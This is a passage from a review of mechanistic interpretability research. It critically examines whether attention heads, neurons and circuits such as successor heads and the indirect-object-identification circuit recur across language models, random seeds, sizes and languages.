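- Without the top token heads, Llama-2-7B could no longer copy nonsense, but it could still translate. Asked to repeat a sentence, it paraphrased it.
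- Without the top concept heads, it got worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms, and could still copy nonsense.

Ablating heads had similar effects in the two Llama models and OLMo, though the effects of ablating token heads were less clear in Pythia. Similar effects from the same intervention in three separately trained models are better evidence of sharing than a common score. But the two kinds of head aren't fully distinct, since some heads in Llama-2-7B attended both to next tokens and to the ends of words.

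Models that share a type of head may still differ in the rest of the circuit, as they sometimes do for induction. Olsson and colleagues reported signs of a second induction mechanism in GPT-2. In this mechanism, the earlier head attends from the second "Mrs" to the first and copies the first one's position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends to the token there. This requires a model that adds position information to the residual stream, which GPT-2 does and Olsson and colleagues' own models did not. On repeated random tokens, the two circuits produce the same attention pattern and can get the same score.

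### Successor heads

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, found another recurring type of attention head, which maps an item in an ordered series to the next one, such as "Monday" to "Tuesday" or "11" to "12". They score heads from the weights, without prompts. They pass a token's embedding through the first MLP block and then through the head, as if the head attended only to that token, and read off the logits. The head succeeds on "Monday" if "Tuesday" gets the highest logit of all the days. They call a head a successor head if it succeeds on more than half of the tokens in eight series, including numbers, months and letters.

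Researchers found successor heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. No head in GPT-2 Large passed the threshold, so successor heads aren't universal even within these families. In Pythia-1.4B, one head scored eight times as high as the next. It also had the largest effect on the correct answer in all 64 numbered lists that the researchers took from real text.

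Gould and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the output of the first MLP block in Pythia-1.4B to test whether successor heads work the same way internally. They found ten "mod-10" features, and numbers with the same last digit tended to depend on the same one. Subtracting the feature for 5 from the representation of "fifth" and adding the feature for 7 made the successor head favour "eighth".

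The team found similar features in Pythia-2.8B and a GPT-2 medium model. The paper's conclusion that successor heads use them "in all cases" goes beyond this evidence, which covers three models, none of them a Llama model. Steering with the features also failed for days and letters, so they don't explain how the head maps "Monday" to "Tuesday".

Heads that had passed the same threshold differed on Roman numerals, which the team had left out of the eight series. The heads in all the Pythia models tested, which had at least 1 billion parameters, did well on them, but the head in the original Llama-7B did not. On ordinary text, the Pythia-1.4B head helped to complete acronyms as well as series. A test made up only of ordered series can't show whether the corresponding heads in other models also help with acronyms.

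The successor score covers more of a circuit than prefix matching does, because it follows a whole path from embedding to logits. But it doesn't measure whether the head attends to the right token. In a numbered list, the last number may be many words back, and two models with equally good successor heads could use different components to find it.

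## Models that differ only in their random seed

Researchers have found induction and successor heads in models that differ in size, training data and architecture, so a mismatch between two of these models' circuits could have many causes. Training one architecture on the same data from several seeds removes most of these causes. The starting weights still vary, as does the order of the training text in some experiments.

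Models that differ only in their random seed have the best chance of sharing circuits. If two such models do the same job with different circuits, there is little reason to expect closer agreement between models of that size from different families. This inference holds only for a given size and training recipe, because larger models, or models trained with a different optimiser, might agree more closely across seeds.

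### Neurons that respond to the same text

An MLP block contains thousands of neurons. Each computes one number from the residual stream and adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to that number. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, asked how many of these neurons have a counterpart in another seed. They used five seeds each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium (about 124 million and 350 million parameters) and repeated the comparison on Pythia-160M. After recording every neuron's activations on 100 million tokens, they did the following:

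1. Correlate a neuron in model $a$ with every neuron in another seed $m$, and keep the highest correlation.
2. Mix the neurons in each layer of $m$ with a random matrix, which approximates a rotation, and find the highest correlation again. This is the baseline, the match one would expect if individual neurons had no special status.
3. Subtract the baseline and average over the other four seeds.

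$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\left(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{a,m} - \max_j \bar{\rho}_{i,j}^{a,m}\right)$$

Here $\rho$ is a correlation with a real neuron and $\bar\rho$ is a correlation with a mixed neuron. The baseline has as many candidates as the real comparison, which guards against the bias that comes from picking the best match. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation $\varrho_i$ was above 0.5.

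In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons counted as universal, just over 1%. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that universal neurons might become rarer as models grow, but they leave the question open. Size alone can't explain their figures, because Pythia-160M has as many layers and neurons as GPT-2 small but a share close to that of GPT-2 medium.

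The neurons that did match were unusually easy to interpret. Many respond to a single word or part of a word. Eighteen of the 26 letters have a universal neuron that responds to the letter itself and, less strongly, to tokens that begin with it. Others respond when the previous token contains a comma, at certain positions in the text, or throughout medical writing. Universal neurons are usually inactive and occasionally very active, as one would expect if each represents one feature. The activations of most other neurons, before the non-linearity, roughly follow a bell curve.

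This suggests that the percentage is low partly because it measures matches between single neurons. If one model spreads a feature over six neurons and another spreads it over eight, no pair of neurons will match, even though both models represent the feature. Gurnee and colleagues also take their result as evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does.

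They found much better agreement when they compared what neurons do to the output without matching individual neurons between seeds. From about the middle of GPT-2 medium onwards, more and more neurons raise the logits of a coherent group of tokens, such as years. In the last layers, the balance shifts suddenly towards neurons that lower the logits of such a group. All five seeds show this pattern, and so do five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The Pythia comparison is between model sizes, though, so it doesn't show how much a 6.9-billion-parameter model would vary between seeds.

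### Universal neurons during training

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, applied the same method to the five GPT-2 small models at three points in training. They used 5 million tokens and compared model $a$ with each of the other seeds separately. The table gives the average percentage of neurons that counted as universal:

| Training steps | Excess correlation above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
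|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

The share of neurons counted as universal depends much more on the threshold than on the training step. Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 multiplies the share by almost five, and there is no principled reason to choose 0.5, so the claim that "1 to 5% of neurons are universal" partly reflects the choice of threshold.

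Nandan and colleagues conclude that universal neurons emerge early. But their first checkpoint is a quarter of the way through training, and by then the share at the 0.5 threshold had already reached 83% of its value at 300,000 steps. The data can't show whether these neurons appeared suddenly, as induction heads do, or gradually. The share grows more slowly between the later checkpoints, but the models are all one size, so this isn't evidence about whether sharing levels off as models grow.

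More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The figure was above 90% in the last two layers and lowest in the early middle layers.

Nandan and colleagues tested whether these neurons matter by setting the neurons' outputs to zero. This changed the model's predictions substantially, and zeroing the universal neurons in the first layer had by far the largest effect. This fits the earlier finding that neurons for single words are concentrated in the first two layers, where they seem to add detail to the token embeddings. All later layers depend on that information.

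The control result is harder to accept. According to the paper, zeroing all the non-universal neurons, about 95% of the MLP neurons in GPT-2 small, changed the predictions very little. That would be remarkable, and it needs replication before anyone relies on it. If the control group was actually a smaller sample, the experiment would show only that universal neurons matter more than average, which is much more plausible.

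### Attention heads across 1,210 training runs

*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* studies 26 configurations of GPT-style models, trained from scratch and ranging from about 7 million to 124 million parameters. Twenty-four of the configurations combine 2, 4 or 8 layers with 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without MLP blocks, and with one of two optimisers. Each was trained with 50 different seeds. The other two are GPT-2 small with each optimiser, trained with five seeds each.

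Their stability score measures how well a head in one run, the anchor, can be matched in the others:

1. Give the anchor and another run the same prompt. Take the attention table of a head in the anchor and that of a head in the same layer of the other run, and compute their cosine similarity.
2. Average this similarity over 100 prompts.
3. Repeat for every head in that layer of the other run, and keep the highest average.
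4. Average these best matches over all the other runs.

For head $i$ in anchor $m$, with $N$ runs and a set of prompts $P$, this gives

$$S_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n \neq m}\;\max_j\;\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\cos\!\left(A_i^m(p),\, A_j^n(p)\right)$$

where $A_i^m(p)$ is the head's attention table on prompt $p$. A layer's stability is the average over its heads.

In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, stability was 1.0 in layer 1 and fell to about 0.70 in layer 5, the least stable layer. Across the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was roughly 40% to 80% of the way through the network. The gap between the most and least stable layers was also wider in deeper models, most clearly at 8 and 12 layers. However, the team trained the 12-layer models on 9 billion tokens of a different dataset and the smaller models on 2 billion, so the 12-layer models differ in more than depth.

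When the researchers let each head match a head in any layer, the scores rose slightly, as expected with more candidates, but the dip remained. Most heads' best matches were still at or near the same depth. Middle-layer heads more often matched heads in neighbouring layers, so part of the difference between seeds comes from similar heads forming in different layers.

These figures lack a chance baseline like the one Gurnee and colleagues used for neurons, and layers can't be compared reliably without one. The same study found that heads within an early or late layer have similar attention patterns, while heads within a middle layer are more distinct. If all eight heads in a layer look alike, any of them will match any head in another run, and the layer will score close to 1 even if no particular head has recurred. A score of 0.70 among distinct heads may reflect more real correspondence than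 a score near 1 among interchangeable ones. Middle-layer heads are harder to match, but the dip in scores doesn't establish how much of that difficulty comes from the seed.

The absolute stability values also depend on prompt length, and fell sharply as the researchers lengthened the prompts from 5 to 50 tokens. They attribute this to more variable interactions between tokens, but part of the drop comes from how stability is measured. The first token can attend only to itself, so its row in the attention table is the same in every head, and the second token can attend only to itself and the first. These constrained rows make up a larger share of the table when the prompt is short, which raises its measured stability.

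### The effect of the optimiser

The researchers noticed that layers with larger query weights, which help determine where a head attends, tended to be less stable. In the 8-layer model described above, the correlation between query weight size and stability was −0.84. They therefore compared Adam, a standard optimiser, with AdamW, which also shrinks the weights a little at every step.

AdamW made heads clearly more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models with MLP blocks and in all the models without them, but only slightly more stable in the 2- and 4-layer models with MLP blocks. The models' ability to predict text hardly changed. So two teams could train equally good models on the same data and find different amounts of sharing between seeds because of one optimiser setting. Anyone who compares sharing across model sizes has to hold that setting fixed.

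It is less certain that AdamW makes the heads do more similar things. Smaller query weights can spread attention more evenly, and two evenly spread patterns resemble each other whatever the heads do. Here too, a chance baseline for each optimiser would distinguish between the two explanations.

The study also ablated heads one at a time in the anchor model. In later layers, unstable heads tended to matter more for predicting text than stable ones, although the correlations were small and noisy. If the tendency is real, some of the heads interpretability researchers would most want to explain are among the least likely to recur in a model trained from another seed.

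The residual stream appeared much more stable than the heads that write to it. However, the researchers measured the stream's stability with CKA, and a CKA of 0.9 isn't on the same scale as an attention-table similarity of 0.7, so the size of the gap is unclear. CKA also ignores rotations, so two residual streams can score 1 even if they represent every feature in a different direction.

### When and where previous-token heads form

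Trott measured a simpler property, attention to the immediately preceding token, in nine seeds each of Pythia-14M, 70M, 160M and 410M. For a sentence of $n$ tokens, a head's score is the average share of attention that each token gives to the one before it:

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i, i-1)$$

He ran the models on ten English stories at 16 checkpoints and tracked the highest-scoring head in each model. The top score rose at very similar times across the 36 models, most sharply between about 500 and 2,000 training steps, and a single curve fitted to all of them accounted for 95% of its variance. The trajectories of models that differed only in seed correlated at 0.99 on average, and those of models of different sizes at 0.95.

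The heads' positions varied much more, especially between model sizes, though the strongest heads tended to form in the middle layers. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and more steeply, and their best heads scored higher.

The high correlations are weaker evidence of shared circuits than they seem, because every trajectory starts low, rises once and then stays fairly high, and any two curves with that shape will correlate strongly. All the models also used the same training recipe, which may explain their similar timing. Aoyama and colleagues found that batch size and text length largely determine when induction heads form, and the same may hold for the simpler heads they depend on. Trott's scores measure only where a head attends, so they don't show that the heads have the same effect on predictions.

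Trott then used a regression over all pairs of models to see which had the most similar trajectories. The correlation between two models' trajectories was 0.05 higher if they were the same size, and 0.03 higher for each tenfold increase in the size of either model. He suggests that this may fit a broader hypothesis that larger models converge on similar representations.

A simpler explanation may be that larger models look more convergent only because the larger sizes in this set are closer together. The regression has no term for the size difference between two models. Pairs that combine Pythia-14M with a larger model differ in size by a factor of about 12 on average, while the remaining mixed pairs differ by a factor of about 3. The 36 models also form 630 overlapping pairs, and treating these as independent makes the estimate seem more precise than it is.

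Trajectories from different model sizes became more alike as the sizes grew, but trajectories from different seeds of one size became, if anything, less alike. Trott divided the distance between different sizes by the spread among seeds of one size. This ratio was 11.4 for the 14M models, 3.4 for 70M, 2.4 for 160M and 4.0 for 410M. It is lower for the larger models partly because their seeds are more scattered.

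### The rotation account

Models trained from different seeds have few neurons that match one to one, but their residual streams look similar. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) proposes that separately trained models of one architecture learn the same features but represent them in rotated coordinates. The architecture doesn't favour particular directions in the residual stream. Rotating every vector in the stream, and adjusting all the weights that read from it and write to it to match, would leave the model's outputs unchanged, setting aside some details of how models normalise the stream.

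McCann tested this on two kinds of model. One is a two-layer transformer with about 104,000 parameters that tracks nested brackets of three types. The other is Pythia-70M, in nine seeds. The test uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and has four steps:

1. Train an SAE on the residual stream of one seed.
2. Apply it to the activations of another seed and measure the explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always predicting the average.
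3. Run both models on the same text and find the rotation that brings the second model's activations $A_2$ closest to the first model's $A_1$:

$$R = \arg\min_{O^\top O = I} \lVert A_2 O - A_1 \rVert_F$$

4. Rotate the second model's activations by $R$ and apply the SAE again.

Without the rotation, the explained variance in Pythia-70M ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 across seven places in the network, so at many of them the SAE did worse than predicting the average. After the rotation, it was between 0.85 and 0.99. The rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones. Their average distance from no rotation was 31.99, and the expected distance for random rotations in 512 dimensions is $\sqrt{2 \times 512} = 32$.

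Good reconstruction is weak evidence of shared features, though. In the bracket model, the SAE reconstructed rotated activations from another seed with an explained variance of 0.976 to 0.990, hardly better than the 0.94 to 0.98 it achieved on random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. A rotation that only lined up the directions in which the two models' activations vary most would achieve most of that score. The random appearance of the rotations isn't evidence of shared features either, because a rotation fitted between two unrelated sets of activations would also look random.

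A more demanding test is whether the same SAE feature is active on the same tokens in both models. In Pythia-70M, the average correlation was 0.01 to 0.08 before the rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 after it, depending on the place in the network. After the rotation, 15% to 51% of features had a correlation above 0.5. The rotation recovers some shared structure, but the correlations would be close to 1 if the two models' features differed only by a rotation.

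One of the paper's findings also conflicts with its main claim. McCann trained a separate SAE on each seed and reports that the directions in the resulting dictionaries matched closely without any rotation, with an average best cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93 in Pythia-70M. If the seeds used randomly rotated coordinates, that figure should be only about 0.16, the best match expected for a given direction among about 4,000 random directions in 512 dimensions. One possible explanation is that the SAEs all started from the same random dictionary and moved little in training, in which case the match would not be evidence about the models.

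### What a rotation leaves unexplained

Even a perfect rotation couldn't explain why so few neurons match. A neuron's activation depends on the product of its input weights $w$ and the residual stream $x$. If both rotate together, the product stays the same:

$$(Rw)^\top (Rx) = w^\top R^\top R\, x = w^\top x$$

If two seeds differed only by a rotation of the residual stream, the queries and keys that determine attention would be unchanged, every neuron would have an exact counterpart, and every head would have a stability of 1. In fact, 1% to 5% of neurons had counterparts, and heads in the least stable layer of an 8-layer model had a stability of about 0.70. Rotation can therefore explain why two residual streams are similar when measured by CKA but differ coordinate by coordinate. It can't explain why the neurons and heads differ.

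The most likely reason for the differences between seeds is that models can divide the same work among their components in many ways. McCann's results on the bracket models are some evidence for this. After a search for the best alignment between two models, including reordering heads and neurons and rotating the residual stream, their weights still differed by far more than the threshold set in advance. The effects of ablating ten components in one model had a correlation of only 0.52 to 0.69 with the effects in another. The models gave almost the same outputs, so they differed in how much of the work each component did. The search may have missed a better alignment, but a longer search that also tried to match activations did no better.

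Whether two models trained from different seeds share a circuit can depend on the level at which we compare them. They could carry much the same information in the residual stream at each depth and still have circuits that don't correspond head by head or neuron by neuron. Arithmetic networks could also share a general algorithm while using different frequencies or representations.

McCann predicts that the rotation account will hold above 10 billion parameters and notes that researchers can test this on existing open models without training new ones. So far, the largest model with evidence for it is Pythia-70M, which has about 70 million parameters. Seed comparisons of neurons and heads have reached only 410 million parameters, in Trott's models, because each additional seed means training another language model from scratch.

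## The indirect object circuit in GPT-2, Pythia and separately trained English and Chinese models

Comparisons between seeds have mostly looked at single neurons and heads. The best evidence on whole circuits with several steps comes from indirect object identification (IOI), the task whose circuit researchers have compared in the most models. These models include several sizes of GPT-2 and Pythia, two multilingual models, and a model trained only on Chinese.

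### How the circuit completes one sentence

Wang and colleagues found that on "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small detects the repeated name, turns attention away from it, and copies the name that is left. Different types of attention head carry out these steps:

1. Previous-token heads act at "and", the word after the first "John". They record there that the preceding word was "John".
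2. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John", and induction heads attend to the "and" that followed it. Both add to the residual stream a signal that this name has occurred before.
3. At the last word, "to", S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and bring the signal over. The S stands for the subject of the sentence, which is John. Their output carries both the identity of the repeated name and its position.
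4. Name-mover heads, also at "to", attend to earlier names and raise the logit of the name they attend to. The output of the S-inhibition heads changes their queries so that they attend less to "John", which leaves "Mary".

GPT-2 small also has negative name movers, which lower the logit of the name they attend to. They too attend mostly to "Mary", so they lower the logit of the right answer.

A model could also solve the task without S-inhibition heads, for example by raising the logits of both names and then lowering the logit of the name that occurs twice. Finding S-inhibition heads in a second model is therefore stronger evidence of a shared circuit than finding that both models answer correctly.

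This description doesn't cover everything GPT-2 small can do. If a prompt repeats both "Mary" and "John", turning attention away from the repeated name no longer singles out an answer. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found that GPT-2 small reuses the same core heads on such prompts, with small changes such as extra input edges. The heads kept their usual functions, although the original circuit as a whole behaved unexpectedly. Two models that match on the standard prompts might still differ on such variants.

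### Heads that change roles in Pythia

Tigges and colleagues tested whether Pythia models of different sizes use this algorithm and whether it changes during training. They extracted circuits for IOI and three other tasks from models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints spread over 300 billion training tokens. They also measured task performance in the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models, where extracting circuits would have taken too much compute.

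Every model except Pythia-70M, which never learned indirect object identification (IOI), ended training at about the same level of performance. Models from 410M to 2.8B learned the task fastest, while the 6.9B and 12B models learned it at about the pace of the 160M model. Name-mover heads formed after 2 to 8 billion tokens at all sizes, just before or during the rise in performance. Larger models eventually stop learning this easy task faster, but that is no evidence about whether their circuits grow more alike. The similar timing of the name-mover heads may come from the shared training recipe, as it seems to for induction heads.

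Individual heads did not keep their roles. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 (layer 4, head 6, counting from zero) began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. The main successor head, 5.9, lost its function late in training, as head 11.0 became a stronger successor head. Performance stayed steady, presumably because other heads compensated, although Tigges and colleagues did not establish how.

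The researchers tracked each head's function with a separate score, so noisy circuit extraction can't explain these changes. To score name movers, they passed a name's vector through the head as if the head attended only to that name, then checked whether the name was among the five tokens with the highest logits.

### Three ratios for three steps

To find out whether the algorithm survived these changes, Tigges and colleagues measured how much of each step came from heads with the expected role. Using path patching, they computed for each step

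$$r = \frac{\sum_{h \in T} \left|E(h \to R)\right|}{\sum_{h} \left|E(h \to R)\right|}$$

Here $R$ is the set of receivers, $T$ is the set of heads with the expected role, and $E(h \to R)$ is the change in the logit difference when head $h$ affects the output only through $R$. The sum in the denominator covers every head that can influence $R$. For example, if the effects of all earlier heads on the name movers add up to 2.0, and the S-inhibition heads account for 1.2, the ratio is 60%.

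| Step | Heads with the expected role | Receivers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the output | Name movers, negative name movers and copy-suppression heads | The logits | Above 70% |
| Redirecting attention | S-inhibition heads | Name movers | Generally above 50% |
| Detecting the repeated name | Induction and duplicate-token heads | S-inhibition heads | Generally above 50% |

They computed the ratios for models from 160M to 2.8B, using every checkpoint after the circuit had formed in the 160M model and about a third of the checkpoints in the others. They reassigned heads to roles at each checkpoint, so a ratio could stay level even if the heads behind it changed. The ratios stayed roughly level and were high at all sizes. The clearest difference was that Pythia-160M, the smallest model that learned the task, had no duplicate-token heads in its circuit, while the larger models did.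 Its induction heads apparently detect the repeated name by themselves.

These ratios are good evidence of a stable algorithm, but Tigges and colleagues give no baseline from random sets of heads of the same size, which would show how far above chance a ratio of 50% is. A baseline would help because the tests for roles were fairly lenient. A head could qualify as a name mover if it passed the copying test on more than 10% of the examples. In the detection step, a head needed only an above-average score for induction or duplicate tokens, though the researchers also inspected attention patterns by eye.

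The first ratio also uses absolute values, so GPT-2 and Pythia could have the same ratio even though copy-suppression heads hurt performance in one and help it in the other.

### Circuit size and the limits of the Pythia study

Tigges and colleagues averaged each circuit's number of nodes over all checkpoints and correlated that average with model size. The correlation was 0.72 for both IOI and subject-verb agreement, 0.9 for Greater-Than, and 0.6 for a task in which the model chooses "he" or "she" to match a name. They suggest that in larger models, more heads take on the same role.

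The IOI correlation is weak evidence. Pythia has six sizes between 70M and 2.8B, and with six points a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, which only the one for Greater-Than does. The smallest IOI circuit also comes from Pythia-70M, which can't do the task, and Tigges and colleagues say that circuits from poorly performing models are generally not meaningful. The number of nodes would also tend to rise with model size if each circuit took up a fixed share of its model.

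They also compared each circuit's nodes with those at earlier checkpoints, using the Jaccard index. Circuits in the 70M and 160M models fluctuated more than those in larger models. Without repeated extractions at a single checkpoint, we can't tell how much of the fluctuation is noise, or whether there is simply less noise in larger models.

Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one model family, whose members share an architecture and a training recipe, and that they chose tasks easy enough for small models. A harder task might allow more algorithms, so large models might solve it in different ways. Their results support a shared algorithm for IOI in Pythia models from 160M to 2.8B parameters, but don't show whether other families use it.

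### Comparing algorithms without describing them

The ratios require someone to propose an algorithm and sort heads into roles. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, tried to determine whether two models use the same algorithm without first working out what it is. Their idea is that two algorithms are equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all those models, so they approximate the comparison with a measure called congruity:

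1. In each model, find the attention heads that don't matter for the task.
2. Create variants of each model by replacing those heads' outputs with their outputs on a prompt in which the names have changed places. The variants should still use the original algorithm, because the heads that carry it out are intact.
3. Measure the distance between two models by how badly a linear map converts the activations of one into those of the other, in both directions.
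4. Check whether model 1 is at least as close to its own variant as it is to model 2. Score 1 if so and 0 if not. Then make the same check starting from model 2.
5. Repeat for $n$ rounds, and add up all the scores to get $s$.

$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

If the algorithms differ, each model should always be closer to its own variant. Both checks then score 1 in every round, so $s = 2n$ and the congruity is 0. If the algorithms are the same, model 2 is in effect another variant of model 1. Each check then scores 1 about half the time, so $s$ is close to $n$ and the congruity is close to 1.

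Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. Each network had to decide whether ten numbers were a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms for this task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and produced 100 networks for each, with different shapes and weights. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Different sorting algorithms had an average congruity of 0.43 with each other, but only 0.01 with the counting algorithms. Congruity can therefore reflect degrees of similarity, at least for networks built to run known algorithms.

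### Congruity between GPT-2 and Pythia

For IOI, Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2 and Pythia models, the largest of which was Pythia-2.8B. They used two earlier circuit studies to identify the heads that didn't matter. Tigges and colleagues had studied Pythia, and Merullo and colleagues, whose study was mainly about circuit reuse between tasks, had found the same IOI circuit in GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model and measured distances on 200 sentences.

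The average congruity was 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. The paper doesn't say which within-family figure belongs to which family, but it names Pythia before GPT-2, and that order suggests 0.73 for Pythia and 0.92 for GPT-2. For a single pair of models, a congruity of 0.13 would normally mean that each was closer to its own variants in about 93% of checks. This falls to about 63% at 0.73 and to 54%, close to chance, at 0.92.

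These results are consistent with GPT-2 models sharing one algorithm and Pythia models sharing another. But models in the same family also share training text and a tokenizer, which could make their activations similar regardless of how they solve IOI. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by testing a task that GPT-2 and Pythia are known to solve in the same way, or one that two Pythia models solve differently. Results from the rearrangement task can't settle this, because none of the networks in it learned from ordinary text.

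The formula can also give a misleadingly high score. Suppose replacing unimportant heads barely changes model 1 but disrupts model 2 so much that model 2 is closer to model 1 than to its own variant. The check from model 1 then always scores 1, and the check from model 2 always scores 0. This gives $s = n$ and a perfect congruity of 1, although neither check's results resemble coin tosses. Reporting the two checks separately would reveal this.

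Sun and Toneva have no firm explanation for why congruity was higher than usual between Pythia-160M and GPT-2 medium, and between Pythia-410M and GPT-2 small, but they suggest that these models' name-mover heads may have something in common. They also conclude that Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B have equivalent algorithms, so interpreting the smaller model would be enough. But the 160M model's circuit has no duplicate-token heads. If the two models do count as equivalent, a missing type of head is only a minor difference under this measure, and anyone who wanted to know how the larger model detects repeated names would still have to examine that model.

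### What similar activations can prove

Sun and Toneva also derived limits on what a comparison of activations can show. Leaving out several error terms, one of their results is

$$d_{\text{interp}} \leq \kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + d_{\text{repr}} + \ldots$$

Here $d_{\text{interp}}$ is the distance between the two algorithms, defined through all the circuits that could implement them, and $d_{\text{repr}}$ is the distance between the two models' activations. The terms $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ measure how much two implementations of the same algorithm can differ. When $\kappa$ is large, similar activations guarantee very little. The small XOR networks that Méloux and colleagues studied have many valid interpretations, which shows how large this difference can be.

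They also prove a precise version of the objection that weak universality is too easy to satisfy. If researchers may describe models at any level of detail, any two models with the same outputs share an algorithm at some level, even if only at the crudest one ("takes this input and gives that output"). With congruity, researchers set the level of detail by choosing which components to alter.

### An English model and a Chinese model

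GPT-2 and Pythia both learned mainly from English text, so the steps in their circuits may be similar because their training data was similar. *The Same but Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-2 small with a distilled version of CPM, a model trained on Chinese. The two have the same architecture and number of parameters. The researchers translated the IOI prompts and names into Chinese, and native speakers checked them.

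GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the other name on 99.5% of prompts, and CPM did so on 84.5%. The right name was the top-ranked token on 97.5% of prompts for GPT-2 but only 57.5% for CPM. So on 27% of prompts, CPM ranked the right name above the other name but ranked some other token above both. CPM's circuit explains the choice between the names, but only part of what the model outputs.

Zhang and colleagues used path patching and found duplicate-token, induction, S-inhibition and name-mover heads in both GPT-2 small and CPM, linked in largely the same order but at different positions. The name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 in GPT-2 small and heads 8.9, 9.10 and 11.7 in CPM, so a Jaccard index over the name movers would be zero. In CPM, the team found only one S-inhibition head, 7.0. As the algorithm predicts, ablating it made the name movers promote both names instead of mainly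 the correct one.

This is some of the best evidence that an algorithm can recur in separately trained models, because the two models were trained on entirely different text. But it comes from only one pair of small models. Zhang and colleagues describe the circuits as nearly the same but give no numerical measure of similarity, and they classified the heads using types already known from GPT-2.

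GPT-2 and CPM differed in the heads that lower a name's logit. Zhang and colleagues found negative name movers in GPT-2 but not in CPM. CPM had a copy-suppression head, 11.2, which lowered the logit of the repeated name. This head received information directly from the duplicate-token heads, not from the S-inhibition head.

### English and Chinese in one model

Zhang and colleagues then tested BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model, on the English and Chinese versions of the task. This test concerns circuit reuse within one model rather than sharing between models. BLOOM preferred the correct name on all the English prompts and 95% of the Chinese ones.

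Zhang and colleagues counted how often each head's contribution to the residual stream exceeded a fixed threshold, using 50 prompts in each language. The counts for English and Chinese IOI correlated at 0.72. As a control, they compared English IOI with an unrelated English task, putting verbs in the past tense, and the counts correlated at 0.48. Much of the similarity between languages may therefore come from heads that are active on almost anything. They noticed that many of the heads shared with the control task were also active on Chinese IOI, but did not measure how many. The difference between 0.72 and 0.48 is a better indication of what is specific to IOI, though it depends on a single control task.

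Path patching showed that most of the heads that mattered in English also mattered in Chinese and had the same roles. BLOOM also had the types of head that Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 small, including negative name movers. The researchers traced a circuit with the same types of head in another multilingual model, Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct.

### A task on which the languages differ

IOI works much the same way in both languages, so shared heads are perhaps unsurprising. Zhang and colleagues also chose a task where English and Chinese differ. In English, the model had to complete prompts such as "Now I walk. Yesterday I also" with "walked". In Chinese, the verb keeps the same form, so the model only had to repeat it. They tested 62 verbs on Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, because BLOOM did poorly on the Chinese version.

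Qwen used some heads for both languages and others mainly for English:

- Copy heads promoted the verb itself, along with related words. Ablating three of them pushed the right verb down by an average of 142 places among the model's possible outputs in English. In Chinese, it pushed verbs down by an average of 202 places.
- Past-tense heads were often active in English but not in Chinese. When the researchers ablated two of them, present-tense verbs rose by an average of 83 places in English. In Chinese, the right verb moved up by fewer than five places.

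The last MLP blocks showed the clearest contrast between English and Chinese. Without the blocks from layer 20 onwards, Qwen chose the past tense over the present for 47% of the English verbs, down from 97%. Its top answer was the right form for 18% of the English verbs, down from 58%. In Chinese, that share fell only from about 25% to 24%, a difference of one verb out of 62.

Qwen seems to add English-specific components to a mostly shared circuit. The Chinese evidence is weaker, because the model's top answer was right for only about a quarter of the verbs even before any ablation. Zhang and colleagues also couldn't run path patching in Chinese, which has no pair of verb forms to contrast, so they located the past-tense heads using only English prompts.

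### Which parts recur across families

Within Pythia, models from 160M to 2.8B use the same algorithm for IOI, with a small difference in how the smallest detects repeated names. GPT-2 small and medium also appear to share a circuit. Across families, the main steps recur, but a later part of the circuit does not:

| Model | Duplicate-token heads | S-inhibition heads and name movers | Heads that lower a name's logit |
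|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Yes | Yes | Negative name movers, which lower the right name |
| Pythia-160M | No | Yes | Copy-suppression heads, which lower the wrong name |
| Larger Pythia models, up to 2.8B | Yes | Yes | Copy-suppression heads, which lower the wrong name |
| CPM (Chinese) | Yes | Yes | A copy-suppression head, which lowers the repeated name |
| BLOOM-560M | Yes | Yes | Negative name movers |
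| Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct | Yes | Yes | Negative name movers |

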